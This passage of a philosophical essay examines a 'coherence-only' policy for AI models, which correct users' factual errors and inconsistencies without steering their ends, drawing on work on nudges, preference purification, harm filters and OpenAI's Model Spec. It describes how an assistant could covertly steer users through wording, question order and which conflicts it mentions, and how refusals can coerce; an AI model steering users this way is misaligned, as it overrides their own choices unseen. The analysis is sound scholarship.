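Luke and Edna both have means-end gaps. An assistant following the coherence-only policy would treat Luke much as his doctor does, but it would remind Edna and offer her the form instead of enrolling her. Joan's ends are inconsistent because she wants both to drink and to drink less, and the nudge strengthens the second wish. The assistant would instead show her the conflict, and she could decide to keep drinking.

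Thomas's case is harder for an assistant because the assistant's wording may create the preference it is trying to serve. He will be content either way, so asking him afterwards cannot show that the advice was good. Sunstein thinks that such cases require directly considering which choice would be better for the person. A coherence-only assistant isn't allowed to do this. It can only set out the risks on both sides as evenly as possible and leave the decision to Thomas.

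Critics doubt that nudges meet the standard in practice. *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018) argues that Thaler and Sunstein's nudges against smoking and overeating often impose ends that the people nudged do not share. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between readings of their standard. One reading relies on latent preferences, the consistent preferences that supposedly underlie a person's inconsistent choices.

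Sunstein has since qualified the standard. In 2020 he proposed a "working presumption" that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of their own well-being, provided they are sufficiently informed and free of bias. The presumption can be overturned when people's ends lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, such as a painful or short one, though he urges great caution. He also supports some compulsory measures, including seat belt laws. So he would sometimes override ends that a coherence-only assistant would leave alone.

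But his latest position gives the policy some support. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues that coercion is easier to justify when most people make the same mistake, and that the case against paternalism is strong when people differ and are informed and unbiased. A correction brings Ruth closer to being informed and unbiased, so by his argument it strengthens the case for deferring to her.

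Sunstein also questions where means stop and ends begin. He borrows an example from the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, in which Norma picks a red box because she thinks it contains an apple, but it contains a pear. Her end might be an apple, a good snack or a good life. If it is a good life, almost everything else she wants is a means, and an assistant could object to nearly any choice while claiming to correct only her means. It could tell Ruth, for example, that a mountain race is a poor means to a good life.

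Engelen (2018), in *Paternalism Revisited*, recommends describing people's goals more specifically and asking which ones they identify with. An assistant could apply this by taking Ruth's end to be whatever she names when she has no further reason to give. If she says she is running only because it will make her happy, the policy lets the assistant correct her using evidence about what makes people happy, which may be more correction than she expected.

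### A billion users and a few companies

An assistant differs from a persuasive friend partly in scale. Ruth's friends will disagree about the race, and she can weigh their opinions against each other. But a few companies decide how assistants used by more than a billion people behave, and an assistant that discouraged racing could discourage every injured runner who consulted it. Even good advice about how to live would do damage at this scale. If an assistant steered a billion people towards settling down and having children, and this suited 99% of them, it would still be steering ten million people towards a life that didn't suit them.

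Mistakes about means spread in the same way. If the assistant were wrong about the supplement, it would mislead everyone who asked about it. But researchers can test a claim about tendons, and the company can correct it if it is wrong, whereas no trial could show that someone was wrong not to want children.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), which considers how AI might promote human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. A company can build a coherence-only assistant without answering that question.

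The companies also have their own interests. Mill thought that people should be free to recommend anything that others are free to do, but he hesitated over advisers who profit from the result, such as the keepers of gambling houses. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) supports "choice engines", AI tools that make up for people's missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose. But he similarly warns that self-interested actors could use these tools to exploit the same weaknesses. A ban on steering users' ends would prevent one kind of abuse, but an assistant could still recommend a supplement because the manufacturer was paying for the recommendation.

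### Whether a refusal coerces the user

An assistant with ends of its own could also refuse to help. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether this is coercion, using the example of an assistant whose moral constraints stop it from buying meat for its user. They think the answer depends on the user's alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, she is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if everyone has to shop through this assistant, by law or in practice, she may well be coerced. Whoever set the constraints would then be coercing her through the assistant, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by restricting their use of their bank account.

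This account weakens the case for applying the policy universally. If users can choose among assistants with different values, a company coerces no one by offering one that won't buy meat or help with risky races. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several differently aligned systems available. They also warn against systems that are too alike, since switching companies achieves little if the new assistant refuses the same requests.

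But people who defend the policy on grounds of neutrality worry about more than coercion. An assistant that never refused anything could still steer its users by what it praised, suggested or left out. Users who notice a refusal can switch to another assistant, but they may never notice steering. Competition therefore protects people better against refusals than against influence on their ends, so the policy's ban on such influence matters even in a competitive market.

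A public vote on an assistant's values is another possible remedy. Its appeal, according to Steingrüber and Baum, is that a fair procedure might justify adopting some values even if nobody can prove which ones are right. But they worry that people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. A neutralist could propose the coherence-only policy as that small area of agreement, since it asks users to accept no ends but their own. However, Steingrüber and Baum also worry that such a minimal agreement would be too weak to regulate AI effectively.

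### Neutral aims and unequal effects

A rule is neutral in aim if nobody adopts it to favour some ends over others, and neutral in effect if it helps all ends equally. John Rawls drew this distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for a state. The coherence-only policy can be neutral in aim, but its effects will be very uneven.

Suppose a developer with €5 million wants to build a resort in the village where Ruth's father grew up, while the villagers want life there to go on as before. The developer's plan has ten steps, from surveys and loans to building permits, and each has a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has about a 35% chance of success, which rises to about 90% if an assistant's corrections raise each step to 99%. For someone whose plan has only one such step, the same help raises the chance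 from 90% to 99%. The developer gains about 55 percentage points and the other person gains nine, although the assistant has treated them alike.

Demanding plans gain more from the assistant's corrections because more can go wrong with them. Definite plans also gain more, because they give the assistant more to check than a villager's vague hope that nothing will change. Users with more money can do more with the same advice. The assistant could tell both sides that the whole site depends on the field beside the river, but only the developer can afford to buy it.

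The neutralist can reply that every rule has unequal effects. If assistants corrected nobody, the advantage would go to people who already plan well or can pay human advisers, as the developer can. To even out the effects, the assistant would have to decide whose ends to hold back, which is the judgement neutrality is supposed to avoid. If the villagers need protection, they can seek it through planning law and taxes, which apply to the developer with or without an assistant. They can also use the assistant themselves to find out when the council meets and how to lodge an objection.

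Mill's view of competition is another part of the reply. Whoever wins a competitive examination or gets into an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, but Mill thought that the losers had no right to be spared it and that society should step in only when the winner had used force, fraud or treachery.

That defence creates difficulties for the neutralist. Mill allowed such competition because he thought it served the general interest for people to pursue their aims even when others lost out. This is a judgement about consequences, and it could change if assistants made the best-equipped competitors much harder to beat. Mill also made an exception for force and fraud, which protects other people whatever the winner wants, and the coherence-only policy has no such protection.

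Coherence-only assistance may also be uneven between ways of living. An assistant that looks for ends, gaps and conflicts is more useful to people who run their lives as a set of projects than to people who take each day as it comes. It may gradually encourage the second group to live like the first, for example by helping to turn a vague liking for the mountains into a six-week training plan. The neutralist can reply that they are free to ask it to stop. But someone who drifts contentedly through life may never think to ask, or may think of it only after the assistant has begun to change how they live.

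## The view that even these corrections impose a choice

The argument from neutrality assumes that an assistant can correct users without favouring some of their ends over others. Several economists and philosophers doubt this, arguing that an inconsistency can usually be resolved in more than one way, so anyone who corrects it has to choose between them. They were writing mainly about governments and welfare economists, so applying their arguments to assistants extends their work.

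### No consistent preference underneath

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

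Many behavioural economists look for an answer in the students' latent preferences, meaning what they would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why owning a mug makes people value it more, but their explanations do not involve an inner chooser who knows the mug's true value.

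Infante and colleagues develop the objection with a thought experiment. Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but these facts may not settle whether the enjoyment is worth the harm. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. If full rationality required a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

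Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, makes a similar point about expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The theory defines which combinations of preferences are consistent, and a great many are. It has no concept of a person's true preferences, so a violation doesn't show which preference is the error. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), argue that if people form preferences only when they choose, there are no earlier preferences to judge the choice against.

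These critics accept that people sometimes make mistakes. Some energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, and Infante and colleagues agree that a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake. Sugden also accepts that beliefs about facts can be wrong. Their criticism therefore has little force against correcting false instrumental beliefs, such as Ruth's belief that the supplement will heal her knee, but much more against correcting inconsistent ends.

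### An assistant that widens opportunities

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. Under his "Opportunity Criterion", as Thoma summarises it, people's welfare increases whenever they keep all their existing options and gain at least one more. The criterion does not require their choices to be consistent. Infante and colleagues suggest that citizens who know their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices.

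An assistant built on this criterion would try to give Ruth more options. It might find a race entry she could transfer to another runner, or a hotel that refunds late cancellations. It would remind her about the medical certificate, because missing the deadline would rule out the race. If she told it on Monday that she wanted to race and on Tuesday that she wanted to take her father to his village, it would revise the plan each day without remarking on the change.

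The criterion gives less guidance when options compete. If Ruth buys a nonrefundable race entry, she secures a place in the race but has less money for the village. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It also gives no clear reason to tell her about the supplement, since she can buy it or leave it whether or not she knows that it doesn't work. An assistant that followed only this criterion would avoid choosing how to resolve Ruth's conflicts, but it might also fail to correct her about the supplement, which is the easiest correction to defend.

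### Three repairs for one cycle

The simplest inconsistency with several repairs is a preference cycle. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, shows how one can arise when somebody compares three flats. With the flats relabelled, they are:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Long | Medium distance |
| B | Medium | Short | Far away |
| C | Small | Medium | Close by |

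Suppose a flat-hunter compares flats on size, commute and closeness to nature, and prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three. She prefers A to B because it is larger and closer to nature. She prefers B to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. And she prefers C to A because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each preference is sensible, but together they are circular.

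Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal puts a different flat on top:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

All three rankings are coherent, so coherence can't be a reason to choose one over the others. Looking for the smallest change doesn't help either, because each ranking reverses exactly one of her preferences. An assistant could suggest reversing the weakest one. If she would pay an extra €50 a month to have A rather than B, €40 to have B rather than C, but only €5 to have C rather than A, the ranking A, B, C seems to disturb her preferences least. But this relies on knowing how strong her preferences are, and the mug experiment suggests that such figures can more than double depending on how someone asks.

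She does have a reason to adopt some ranking. Suppose she has a contract for flat C, and an estate agent charges €100 for each change. She pays to swap C for B, then B for A, and then A for C, and ends up where she started with €300 less. Thoma accepts that this kind of argument, known as a money pump, may show that rational people must settle on a consistent ranking. But neither the argument nor her own wishes need determine which one. She may want a tasteful flat without knowing exactly where tastefulness begins, or there may be no fact about how many extra square metres make up for ten more minutes on the train. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for concluding that because people ought to have precise preferences, there is already a precise answer about what is best for them.

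Infante and colleagues note that people can also avoid a money pump without ranking their options, because someone who never exchanges anything can't lose money by exchanging in circles.

When a person's wishes leave a gap, an adviser may fill it with the adviser's own values. Thoma finds signs of this in work on nudges, which often assumes that consumers really prefer the healthier of two foods. An assistant could do the same if Ruth preferred the race to the village, the village to a quiet summer, and the quiet summer to the race. Its makers might worry about injured knees and design it to reverse her preference for the village over the quiet summer, making the quiet summer her first choice. The assistant could truthfully say that it had removed an inconsistency, but its makers' concern about knees would have determined which preference it reversed.

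Sharon Street's theory supports much of the case for the policy, but it doesn't supply the missing answer. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the reverse. Street holds that people don't really make a judgement if they knowingly contradict it, so the diner seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both would make a decent lunch.

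Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement the person holds more deeply. If the diner is allergic to nuts and the chilli contains them, her wish for a long life outweighs her wish for chilli. But her judgements about soup and salad are equally shallow. Her judgement that she ought to eat something may give her a reason to have one or the other, but it doesn't favour either dish. Street could add a principle that people have some reason to take any means sufficient to achieve their ends. Then the diner would have a reason to eat the soup, but someone who wanted to stop feeling hungry would also have a reason to kill himself. A coherence-only assistant can tell the diner that she can't follow both judgements, but Street's theory gives it no basis for recommending the soup.

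### Dropping the end instead of taking the means

A means-end gap can also have more than one repair. The philosopher John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), interprets the requirement to take the means to one's ends as having "wide scope". The difference from a narrow reading lies in what rationality requires:

- *Narrow scope:* If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, rationality requires you to intend the means.
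- *Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you intend the means.

On the narrow reading, someone who intends to burn down a barn and believes he needs petrol is rationally required to get petrol. On the wide reading, rationality only forbids the combination of intending to burn the barn, believing he needs petrol and not intending to get any. He can avoid this by getting petrol or leaving the barn alone. Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, have defended narrow readings of at least some such requirements.

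The coherence-only policy already reflects the wide view, since it allows Ruth either to see a doctor or to drop the race. She could also become coherent by persuading herself that the organisers won't check for certificates, but an assistant following the policy would correct that false instrumental belief, leaving her with the first two options.

But an assistant has to put the correction into words. It might offer to find Ruth a doctor's appointment, which treats the race as settled. Or it might ask whether she would rather get the certificate or drop the race, which could make her doubt a plan she had never questioned. A deferential assistant would favour the first wording, since Ruth has said she wants to race. But an assistant that always offered the missing means and never mentioned giving up the end would probably encourage people to persist with their plans, which might be wrong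 for users who take on too much.

### Correcting attitudes to risk

An economist who could measure people's ends separately from their mistakes might have a principled way to choose the repair. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method for doing this in 2001. They had in mind cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who had earlier given inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks.

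Their method uses prospect theory, which describes how people typically depart from expected utility theory. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and to act as if some probabilities were higher or lower than they are. Thoma examines the method under the name "debiasing". It works roughly as follows:

1. Record the person's choices between gambles.
2. Use prospect theory to estimate how much they value each outcome, how much extra weight they give to losses, and how they adjust the probabilities.
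3. Keep the values of the outcomes as a measure of their ends, and discard the other two estimates as biases.
4. For each gamble, multiply the value of each outcome by its true probability and add up the results.
5. Treat the gamble with the highest total as the one they should prefer.

Thoma tests the idea on the cautious Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally. He can have 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100 or none. He takes the 47, and would take the gamble only if the certain offer fell below 45. Prospect theory could describe his caution as treating a 50% chance as if it were 45%, which makes the gamble worth 45 cookies to him. Debiasing would restore the 50% and raise the gamble's worth to 50 cookies, so under the method he should take it.

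But the Cookie Monster knows the chance is 50%, and expected utility theory allows his caution. Suppose having no cookies has a utility of 0 and having 100 has a utility of 1. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5. If 45 cookies also have a utility of 0.5, then 47 have slightly more, so taking them is consistent with the theory. The utilities then reflect his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

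Thoma also imagines the Cookie Monster's cousin, Cookie Aficionado, who values all cookies equally too but takes the gamble. Thoma considers both rational. They have the same end and pursue it in different ways. Debiasing would make the Cookie Monster choose as his cousin does, and so would impose risk neutrality, which means caring only about the average result and not about how uncertain it is.

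A defender of debiasing could reply that the Cookie Monster's choices were consistent to begin with, whereas the method is meant for people whose choices are not. The best-known example of such people comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version that Thoma gives, a fair draw picks one of 100 tickets, and people face two separate choices:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
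|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
| First choice, risky | €250 million | €1.25 billion | Nothing |
| Second choice, safer | Nothing | €250 million | €250 million |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | €1.25 billion | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination if they care only about the money. Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option they take, and the two choices are identical on the remaining tickets. To be consistent, they can take the safe option both times or the riskier option both times.

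For someone who values every euro equally, debiasing would mean recommending the riskier option both times, because its average winnings are higher. In the first choice it averages €347.5 million, against €250 million for the safer option, and in the second €125 million against €27.5 million. But choosing the safer option both times is just as consistent. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which pattern better reflects the person's attitude to risk.

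Leonard Savage, who helped found expected utility theory, gave the inconsistent answers himself when he first saw a version with smaller prizes. He then restated the problem in terms of lottery tickets and asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he wouldn't, and changed his second answer to the cautious one. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think that his way of reflecting on the problem led to the only correct solution.

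Thoma also doubts whether the method measures people's ends at all. Two people may make identical choices even though one cares only about money and the other also wants, for its own sake, to avoid any chance of a loss. Prospect theory would describe them in the same way, but discarding the second person's aversion to losses would discard one of her ends. If an economist has to impose consistency, Thoma prefers finding the consistent pattern closest to the person's actual choices, which for the Cookie Monster would mean leaving his choice alone.

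An assistant would likewise stop being neutral if it replaced one rational way of pursuing an end with another. Suppose Ruth could pay €30 to insure a €400 booking that she has a 5% chance of losing. Her expected loss without insurance is €20, so the policy would leave her €10 worse off on average. The assistant can tell her this, but if it called the insurance a mistake for that reason alone, it would be correcting her attitude to risk, and her ends don't require her to be risk neutral.

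### Letting the user choose the repair

Defenders of the coherence-only policy can reply that the assistant only reports the conflict, and the user chooses the repair. This would avoid most of the objections so far, which concern people who choose a repair on someone else's behalf. Thoma notes that economists could ask people to make their preferences precise, but considers this impractical at scale. Bleichrodt and his co-authors thought the best method was to interview people about their inconsistent answers, and described their own corrections as "quick and dirty". An assistant is already in conversation with each of its users, so it can easily ask them.

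But users' answers may not reveal anything they wanted all along. Thoma points out that people may settle on a ranking arbitrarily to make a choice, while their underlying desires stay as vague as before. If Ruth chose the village after seeing that her preferences were circular, the assistant should help her plan that trip. It shouldn't conclude that she had never really wanted to race, or remind her of her answer whenever she mentioned running.

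Thoma's 2021 paper offers a second reply: we can learn what people want from their ordinary choices even if they have no latent preferences. In this account, people's ends are their desires about features of the options, such as wanting food that is tasty, cheap and healthy. Their preferences between particular dishes are attempts to weigh these desires, and people may form those preferences only when they have to choose. This also answers Rizzo and Whitman, because a choice can be mistaken in light of the person's desires even if no preference existed beforehand.

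Thoma defends a two-step method proposed by the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. First, the economist sets aside choices that are clearly mistaken. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid mince pies because he doesn't know they contain no meat. The economist then looks for consistent patterns in the remaining choices. If a customer never takes liquorice when another snack is available, the economist concludes that the other snacks are better for her. If she takes chocolate or a banana depending on which is at eye level, the economist leaves open which is better.

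An assistant using this method would tell the vegetarian about the mince pies and say nothing about the chocolate and the banana. It would correct less than the coherence-only policy does, because it would not try to resolve every inconsistency. Sugden questions even the first step, since it requires knowing how people described the options to themselves when they chose. An economist with only a record of purchases may have no way to find out, but an assistant can ask the vegetarian why he left the pies.

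In 2012, Hausman recommended that economists purify people's preferences of mistakes. He has since changed his mind, and in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) he agrees with the critics that many preferences don't exist until people need them. His example of a clear error is Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who doesn't want to poison herself but drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. The case of his friend Mary is less clear. She is close to having diabetes, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse knowing what is in it, and regrets it the next morning. Mary may be a disciplined person who slipped, or someone who loves food and hasn't escaped a strict upbringing, and Hausman doubts that a policymaker could know which.

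Hausman suggests relying on rules of thumb about prudent choices, which apply to most people but not to everyone. For example, cafeterias should display healthier food more prominently, because this does little harm and probably benefits many customers. His standard settles cases that consistency leaves open, but it relies on a general idea of prudence that a particular customer may not share. A coherence-only assistant couldn't use it to correct Mary unless she had asked for that kind of advice. One advantage of his proposal is that he admits where its standard comes from. Thoma similarly allows that policymakers might use outside values to settle what people's own attitudes leave open, if they do so openly and under democratic control.

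### How the question steers the answer

Letting users choose the repair would fully answer this objection if the assistant could ask them without influencing their choice. It may not be able to when their preferences form a cycle. Suppose that, to keep things simple, the assistant asks Ruth to compare two plans and then to compare the winner with the third. The order of the comparisons may influence which plan she ends up with.

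- If it starts with the race and the village, she picks the race. She then prefers the quiet summer to the race, so she ends up with the quiet summer.
- If it starts with the village and the quiet summer, she picks the village. She then prefers the race to the village, so she ends up racing.
- If it starts with the quiet summer and the race, she picks the quiet summer. She then prefers the village, so she ends up going there.

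Whichever plan the assistant leaves out of the first comparison wins. Ruth answers honestly and the assistant never recommends a plan, but the order of its questions determines how she spends her summer.

Showing her all three plans together would prevent this, but they would still appear in some order, with some details more prominent than others. The wording matters too. Sugden imagines someone who unexpectedly wins a competition and can take €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. She may see both prizes as gains, or she may feel that she already has the €100 and would be risking it, which makes the gamble less attractive. Sugden thinks it would be a mistake to ask which view is correct. An assistant that explains the choice to her can hardly avoid suggesting one of them.

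Even the time of day can affect what people choose. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. As Infante and colleagues report, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An assistant that pointed out a conflict between someone's diet and their love of pastries might get a different answer in the late afternoon than just after lunch.

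The assistant also decides which conflicts to mention. Most people have many ends that compete for time and money, and few would want to hear about every conflict. If an assistant mentioned conflicts only when they involved health or savings, it would push people towards health and savings even though it left every decision to them.

To address this, the assistant can describe a choice in more than one way, put the options in random order and ask again later if nothing is urgent. If the answer changes, it can tell the user that she doesn't seem to have a firm preference and that either choice would be reasonable. With random ordering, the assistant would still influence each user, but it wouldn't push them all in the same direction, which matters when it has very many users. Choosing which conflicts to mention is harder to make neutral, because it requires some view of what is important.

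### Users who do not want to be consistent

Some users may not want to hear about their inconsistencies at all. Sugden imagines an interviewer asking a woman to reconsider two inconsistent choices. She replies that she has no firm preference between the options and that her leaning changes with how they are described. She asks why she needs to reconsider either choice. Sugden thinks private citizens are entitled to make one choice at a time, according to what seems important at that moment.

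Other people do regard their inconsistency as a failure. Sugden's *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) describes a dinner party at which Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. They had apparently wanted to stop eating even while they ate, so he was helping them do what they thought best. Sugden contrasts them with Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing that it is sensible. An expert may say that Bill is making an error, but Bill isn't acting against his own judgement. A coherence-only assistant could tell Bill about the risk to his heart if he wants to stay healthy, but it couldn't tell him that he secretly wants to eat less fat.

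Sugden thinks people who decide on behalf of others are in a different position. A public official should be able to give consistent reasons for decisions that affect citizens. Sugden suggests that the same may apply to a financial adviser, whose client may expect a consistent investment plan without having much idea of what it should be. The adviser can build a consistent model that roughly fits the client's attitudes to risk, without claiming to have discovered the client's true preferences. Sugden calls this "regularisation".

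An assistant that only answers Ruth's questions can let her change her mind as often as she likes. But if she asks it to book her whole summer, it needs a ranking of her options, or it will keep making and cancelling reservations. It should tell her which ranking it has assumed, so that she can change it.

In other cases, a defender of the policy can fall back on the restriction suggested by Kolodny's doubt about coherence, and have the assistant raise only inconsistencies that make the user lose something she cares about. Thoma observes that going back and forth between two flats isn't against someone's interests if neither is clearly better for her and changing costs nothing. Ruth can likewise switch between the race and the village every day while both bookings are refundable. The day before the refunds end, the assistant should tell her that changing her mind later will cost her €400,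 which she may want to know even if she doesn't care about consistency.

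## The view that the policy needs fixed limits to protect others

Suppose Carl plans to kill his uncle to get his house, but the poison he has chosen would only make his uncle ill. Carl has a false instrumental belief, so under the coherence-only policy as worded, the assistant should correct it and then help him with a plan that works. Many people who like the policy would reject this result. They would keep the deference to users' ends but add fixed limits, which are restrictions on what the assistant will help with that do not depend on the user's ends.

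A fixed limit has to cover corrections as well as direct help. If an assistant refused to order the poison but told Carl it was too weak, it would still have helped him. It could more safely point out a conflict among his ends, for example that a murder conviction would keep him from seeing his daughter grow up, but he might then ask how to avoid getting caught.

### The artificial moral advisor and its filters

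Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, faced the same problem with software meant to help people live up to their own moral standards. In their opening example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. The advisor would gather the facts relevant to her moral criteria, compare her options and recommend the one that best fits those criteria. If she had no worked-out moral view, it would ask what she considered right in various situations, derive rules from her answers and store them for later.

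Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor tailors its verdicts to the user's principles, so each piece of advice amounts to a conditional, such as "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant". A strict utilitarian would get advice based only on expected utility. A Catholic who was unsure what Church doctrine required could use a version that Catholic experts had programmed.

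The obvious objection is that the advisor would work equally well with the criteria "of a saint or a psychopath". Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will sometimes lead users to rethink their principles, but this may not improve someone who has no commitment to being moral. So they propose "moral filters" that restrict which criteria the advisor accepts. For instance, it might never advise anyone on killing or stealing. A panel of moral experts could help choose the filters, and users could follow any moral view they liked within them.

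Giubilini and Savulescu justify the filters on pragmatic and political grounds. People with different values have to live together, and liberal societies already protect lives and enforce tolerance whether or not everyone accepts the principles behind these rules. They would extend this practice to software, and think they can do so without deciding whether moral relativism is true.

They admit that simple filters will sometimes give the wrong result, since it may be right to kill an attacker or to steal food for someone who is starving. They reply that such cases are rare, and that users who know about the filters are no worse off than they would be without the advisor. This is convincing for an optional app, but less so for an assistant that people rely on to shop and manage their money, because they may no longer have another quick way to act.

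### Preferences that do not count

Theories that judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences face a similar problem. John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, argued in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) that society should satisfy people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. But he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice.

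Counting the victim's preferences is not always enough to protect him. Suppose 1,000 spectators each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching a man suffer, and he loses 500 units. His suffering then raises total satisfaction by 500 units. Excluding the spectators' sadistic pleasure would leave only his loss of 500 units.

Harsanyi justified the exclusion by arguing that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. This explains why a designer who builds an assistant out of kindness need not let it help a sadist, but a company that helps people only because they pay would need a different reason to refuse.

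Robert Goodin's "Laundering Preferences" (1986) distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter, such as a bill of rights, blocks certain outcomes whatever people want, while an input filter discards certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Suppose a council can put a rubbish tip at either of two sites, and some residents favour the second because they hate the family living beside it. A bill of rights may allow both sites, but an input filter would discard the preferences based on that hatred.

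Goodin also argued that respect for people's preferences can itself support laundering, because people have preferences about what they prefer. Someone may feel spite and wish that he didn't. A coherence-only assistant could already point this out as a conflict between his ends, but it would find no such conflict in a contented sadist.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Harsanyi's exclusion in *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes machines that learn people's preferences and try to satisfy them. In Russell's model, Alice cares about her own well-being and gives some weight to Bob's. The weight is positive if she is kind and negative if she enjoys his misery. Russell suggests that designers may have to make machines ignore sadists' wish for others to suffer.

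Envy (E) and pride (P) complicate this, because they depend on how well Alice is doing compared with Bob. If A is her well-being and B is his, then:

Alice's utility = A + C × B − E × (B − A) + P × (A − B)

Collecting the terms gives:

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × A + (C − E − P) × B

Suppose Ruth, the runner with the injured knee, has a rival in the mountain race. She likes him a little (C = 0.2), but she also envies him (E = 0.2) and would be proud to beat him (P = 0.3). Her weight on his well-being is then 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so she is better off when he does worse, as a mild sadist would be. A filter that removed every negative weight would remove ordinary competitiveness along with malice.

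Excluding malicious ends also wouldn't rule out Carl's plan to murder his uncle. Carl bears him no ill will and would be just as happy if the old man gave him the house, so murder is only his means. Under Harsanyi's theory, the uncle's wish to live would still count, but an assistant that serves one user doesn't add up everyone's preferences. It therefore needs limits on what it helps people do, whatever their motives. Such limits are also easier to apply, because the assistant can read a request but usually has only the user's word for the motive behind it.

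### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's rules work mostly as output filters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

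The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this "chain of command" fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), has five levels of authority, listed here from highest to lowest:

- *Root:* rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override.
- *System:* rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the user's age.
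- *Developer:* instructions from people who build applications on the models.
- *User:* requests from the person using the application.
- *Guideline:* defaults that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. In the examples from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), safety rules override a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the policy against abuse, because that policy has less authority than the user.

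The root rules are mostly prohibitions. In the 2025 version they concerned catastrophic risks, direct physical harm to people, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on breaking the law and exposing private information. He considers this a bad change, although most key elements remain. OpenAI has kept its separate "red lines", which rule out using its models for purposes such as genocide, terrorism and mass surveillance.

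In 2025, OpenAI also treated harmful instructions as a separate risk from misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, and execution errors, where it understands the task but does it badly. A harmful instruction can cause harm without either of these. Carl's uncle could die even though the model understood Carl perfectly and made no mistakes. Making the model better at following its user doesn't reduce this risk and may increase it. In Mowshowitz's summary of the 2026 list, harmful instructions from users and developers remain a separate category, alongside manipulation by third parties and failures that originate with the model.

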